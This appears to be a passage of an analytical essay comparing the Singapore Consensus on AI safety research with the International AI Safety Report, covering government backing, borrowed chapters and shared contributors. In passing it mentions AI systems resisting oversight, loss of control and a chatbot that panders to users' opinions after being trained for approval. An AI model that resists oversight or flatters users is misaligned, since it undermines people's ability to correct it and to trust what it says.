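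The 2026 edition also makes bolder claims about agreement. It singles out three subjects as critical after the past year's developments: misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist oversight. This makes it more useful to a funder than the 2025 list, but is hard to reconcile with the admission that contributors disagree about how to prioritise. Bengio and colleagues also hope to highlight agreement between scientists and policymakers, whereas the first edition aimed only to help the two groups talk. Their conclusion goes beyond technical research to call for robust policies and argue that treating AI as a race between great powers serves no country's population. Many contributors may well agree, but the process was designed to collect research topics, so it is not good evidence that they do.

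## What it takes from the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The countries present, the EU and the UN agreed to support a review of the evidence on advanced AI, its risks and ways to reduce them. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the review and supplied a secretariat, according to the UK government (2025). In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, as the inspiration.

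The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published in May 2024, had 75 expert contributors. The full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96: Bengio as chair, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 people in the writing group, 32 senior advisers and a 33-member Expert Advisory Panel. Civil-society organisations and companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Zhipu, also reviewed the text. The writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Because the field moves so quickly, they included some that was not peer-reviewed.

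The International AI Safety Report's writers had full discretion over its content, and they recommend no specific policies. Bengio adds that the British government agreed to their complete independence. The credits list the secretariat's staff, from the UK AI Safety Institute and Mila, separately from the writers. The Singapore Consensus has no such separation, since IMDA staff helped to coordinate the writing.

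### What government backing means

Song and colleagues describe the International AI Safety Report as "backed by 33 governments". Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, so the number is right only if the three international organisations count as governments.

Nominating an adviser is a fairly weak form of backing. Some nominees were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Denise Wong of IMDA. Others worked at universities, and Japan's worked for Sony. According to the report's disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported its development. The 30 countries supported the review and had a say in it through their nominees, but they did not sign its findings. Drawing on the report therefore does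 not give the Singapore Consensus government approval.

### What "builds on" amounts to

Song and colleagues cite an associated chapter of the International AI Safety Report by number at the start of each research area, which is the most visible link between the two documents.

| Research area in the 2025 Consensus | Associated chapter |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 3.3, Risk identification and assessment |
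| Development | 3.4.1, Training more trustworthy models |
| Control | 3.4.2, Monitoring and intervention |

Three chapters of the International AI Safety Report closely match sections of the Consensus, in the same order. All three are in the third part of the report, on technical approaches to risk management. The next chapter, on technical methods for privacy, has no matching section in the Consensus.

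The Singapore Consensus also borrows the definition of general-purpose AI, with a small change. The International AI Safety Report counts an AI model, the trained engine inside an AI product, as general-purpose if it can be adapted to many tasks, and counts a system as general-purpose if it is based on such a model. The Singapore Consensus applies the test of adaptability directly to systems. The two also classify similar technology differently. The report gives AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, as an example of general-purpose AI, whereas the Singapore Consensus gives an earlier AlphaFold as an example of a system that lacks generality. These differences have little effect on the list of research.

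The Singapore Consensus also credits the report with inspiring its defence-in-depth structure. The International AI Safety Report illustrates defence in depth with vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. It calls the approach prominent but lists it as one entry in a long table of risk-management practices, whereas the Consensus uses it to organise the whole document. The fit is imperfect because risk assessment, unlike a mask, gives no protection until somebody acts on the result. The Consensus's diagram of the three areas is more accurate. It shows design and control as ways to make a system behave, and assessment as a check on whether they have worked.

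The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face when AI changes quickly. If they act early, on thin evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for proof, the harm may arrive before society is ready. Cheating with AI in education, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The report notes that early-warning systems may ease the dilemma, but it leaves the choice to policymakers. Song and colleagues restate the dilemma, crediting the report, and use it as a reason to do research. They conclude that transparency and early risk assessment are "key".

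Song and colleagues quote the report's executive summary on loss of control. The passage begins with the broad consensus that current AI lacks the capabilities to pose this risk. Opinion on the next several years varies greatly: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely ...", and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe.

The text around the quotation leans a little further towards concern. The report defines loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios", but Song and colleagues leave "hypothetical" out of their definition. Their only example of the range of opinion comes from the worried end, a statement signed by AI executives and researchers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

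### From a chapter to a research priority

Prospective risk analysis, the study of risks before a system is finished or a harm has occurred, shows how a passage in the report became an entry in the Consensus. The International AI Safety Report observes in chapter 3.3 that AI developers mostly assess risk by testing a finished model and turning the results into estimates. It gives two reasons not to rely on this method. Test results reveal little about risk without assumptions about how people will use a system, and people can use a general-purpose system in countless ways. A good score can also mislead, since a language model that passes the bar exam may still be unable to write an effective legal brief.

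In other safety-critical industries, engineers analyse what could go wrong, why, and with what consequences before a design is complete, using methods such as causal mapping and the Delphi technique. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, for instance with a risk matrix, which plots likelihood against impact. The writers conclude that AI developers often overlook this stage, so they may miss or misjudge serious risks.

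Song and colleagues turn this criticism into a section of their chapter on risk assessment. They open with the evidence dilemma and argue that assessing risks that have not yet materialised often requires prospective methods. They note that nuclear safety, cybersecurity and aircraft control already use such methods, but AI risk assessment seldom does. For this last point they cite the International AI Safety Report, an article by the risk-management specialist Malcolm Murray, and a paper that Casper co-wrote.

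Then comes a list of techniques, which they credit to the report:

- exploring possible futures, through scenario analysis, horizon scanning and threat modelling
- calculating the probability of failures, as the nuclear and aerospace industries do
- collecting and combining expert judgements, for example with the Delphi method
- systems thinking
- mapping causes, for example with a bow-tie diagram, which links the causes of an accident to its consequences

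The report's table of risk-management practices includes scenario analysis, threat modelling, the Delphi method and the bow-tie method. It sorts practices by the stage of risk management they support, and Song and colleagues regroup them by type.

The result is a little odd as a research priority, because the section mostly recommends established techniques without saying which open questions about them researchers should answer. Chapter 3.3 of the report contains a clearer research problem. Its writers warn that nobody has a fully validated, systematic way to assess how severe or likely the harms of general-purpose AI are. Song and colleagues address that problem in a separate section on metrology, the science of measurement.

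### What the Singapore Consensus adds

The International AI Safety Report assesses evidence, and the Singapore Consensus lists research that people should do. This was a smaller step than it sounds, because the report already contained a short list. Among its key findings are six questions on which its writers see "broad consensus among researchers" that progress would help:

- how fast AI will advance, and how to measure this
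- which risk thresholds are sensible
- how policymakers can get information relevant to public safety
- how to assess risks reliably
- how AI models work internally
- how to design AI that behaves reliably

Song and colleagues break most of these questions into detailed topics. The claim that researchers agree on what to study therefore predates the Singapore conference. It appeared in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired.

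The framework for the development section came from elsewhere. Song and colleagues call it a "classic safety engineering framework" and do not credit it to the report, although they associate the section with chapter 3.4.1. Besides specification and verification, it includes validation, which checks whether the specified behaviour is what users and society need. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot to say things that users approve of may end up with one that panders to their opinions. That chatbot passes verification because it meets its specification, but it fails validation because the specification was a poor one.

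The Consensus also draws on 13 other agendas and on individual papers. For example, Bengio's paper on Scientist AI dates from February 2025, after the International AI Safety Report came out.

### People who worked on both

Six of the people who planned the 2025 Consensus or coordinated its writing are in the contributor list of the January 2025 report.

| Person | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
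|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Planning committee |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead | Writing coordinator |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Writing coordinator |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Planning committee |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser | Planning committee |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | Planning committee |

They make up half of the 12 planners and coordinators. Only six of the other 101 contributors to the Consensus were among the report's 96 experts. Shayne Longpre, Julian Michael and Kwan Yee Ng had been in the report's writing group, and David Dalrymple had been a senior adviser. Singapore had nominated Wong to the advisory panel, and China had nominated Yi Zeng. The overlap was therefore concentrated among the planners and coordinators, who had the most influence over the Consensus text.

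The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report share some writers, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. When both identify the same research gap, part of the explanation may be that some of the same people wrote about it twice. The strongest evidence for this is that Mindermann and Casper had writing roles on both. Russell, Song and Zhang's involvement is weaker evidence, because they advised on the report but were not in its writing group.

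The other six planners and coordinators, including Tegmark and both IMDA officials, had no listed role in the report, so the overlap does not show that the report's team controlled the Singapore Consensus. The overlap is also not a reason to distrust the borrowed passages, since companies and civil-society organisations had already reviewed the report.

### The second editions

The second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, five months before the second Singapore Consensus. It narrowed its focus to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Casper was again in the writing group, and Mindermann advised the chair. Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers, contributed to the 2026 Consensus, as did Murray and Ben Bucknall, two of the report's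 three chapter leads.

In the 2026 Singapore edition, Bengio and colleagues no longer say that their document "builds on" the International AI Safety Report, and instead call it an "agenda-focused complement". This is a better description, since the report assesses evidence and the Consensus sets out a research agenda. They still borrow from the report, linking their new area, societal resilience, to its new chapter on the subject. They also keep the evidence dilemma but drop the list of foresight techniques. They now describe the danger of waiting as the neglect of certain risks, a point they credit to Casper's paper.

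Nobody seems to have fully updated the other chapter references. The section on risk assessment still cites chapter 3.3, which in the new report covers technical safeguards and monitoring. The section on control cites chapter 3.3.2, which is in neither report's table of contents.

The description of the report's backing also changed, from 33 governments to "29 national governments". Most of the drop comes from the Singapore text no longer counting the EU, the OECD and the UN, which appear with 29 countries on the new advisory panel's published list. "Backed" is still a generous word, because Bengio and colleagues state in the second report that the panel "provided technical feedback only". In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report credits the backing to the panel, not to governments. Britain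 still helps to run the secretariat, which its technology ministry had promised to provide until the report found a long-term international home (DSIT, 2025).

The United States accounts for the rest of the drop. It nominated a panel member for the first report, in January 2025, but is missing from the list in the second, in 2026, which keeps the other 29 countries, including China, and adds none. The word "including" introduces the list, so the list may be incomplete, and it doesn't explain the absence. Still, the Singapore text's figure of 29 matches a panel without an American nominee.
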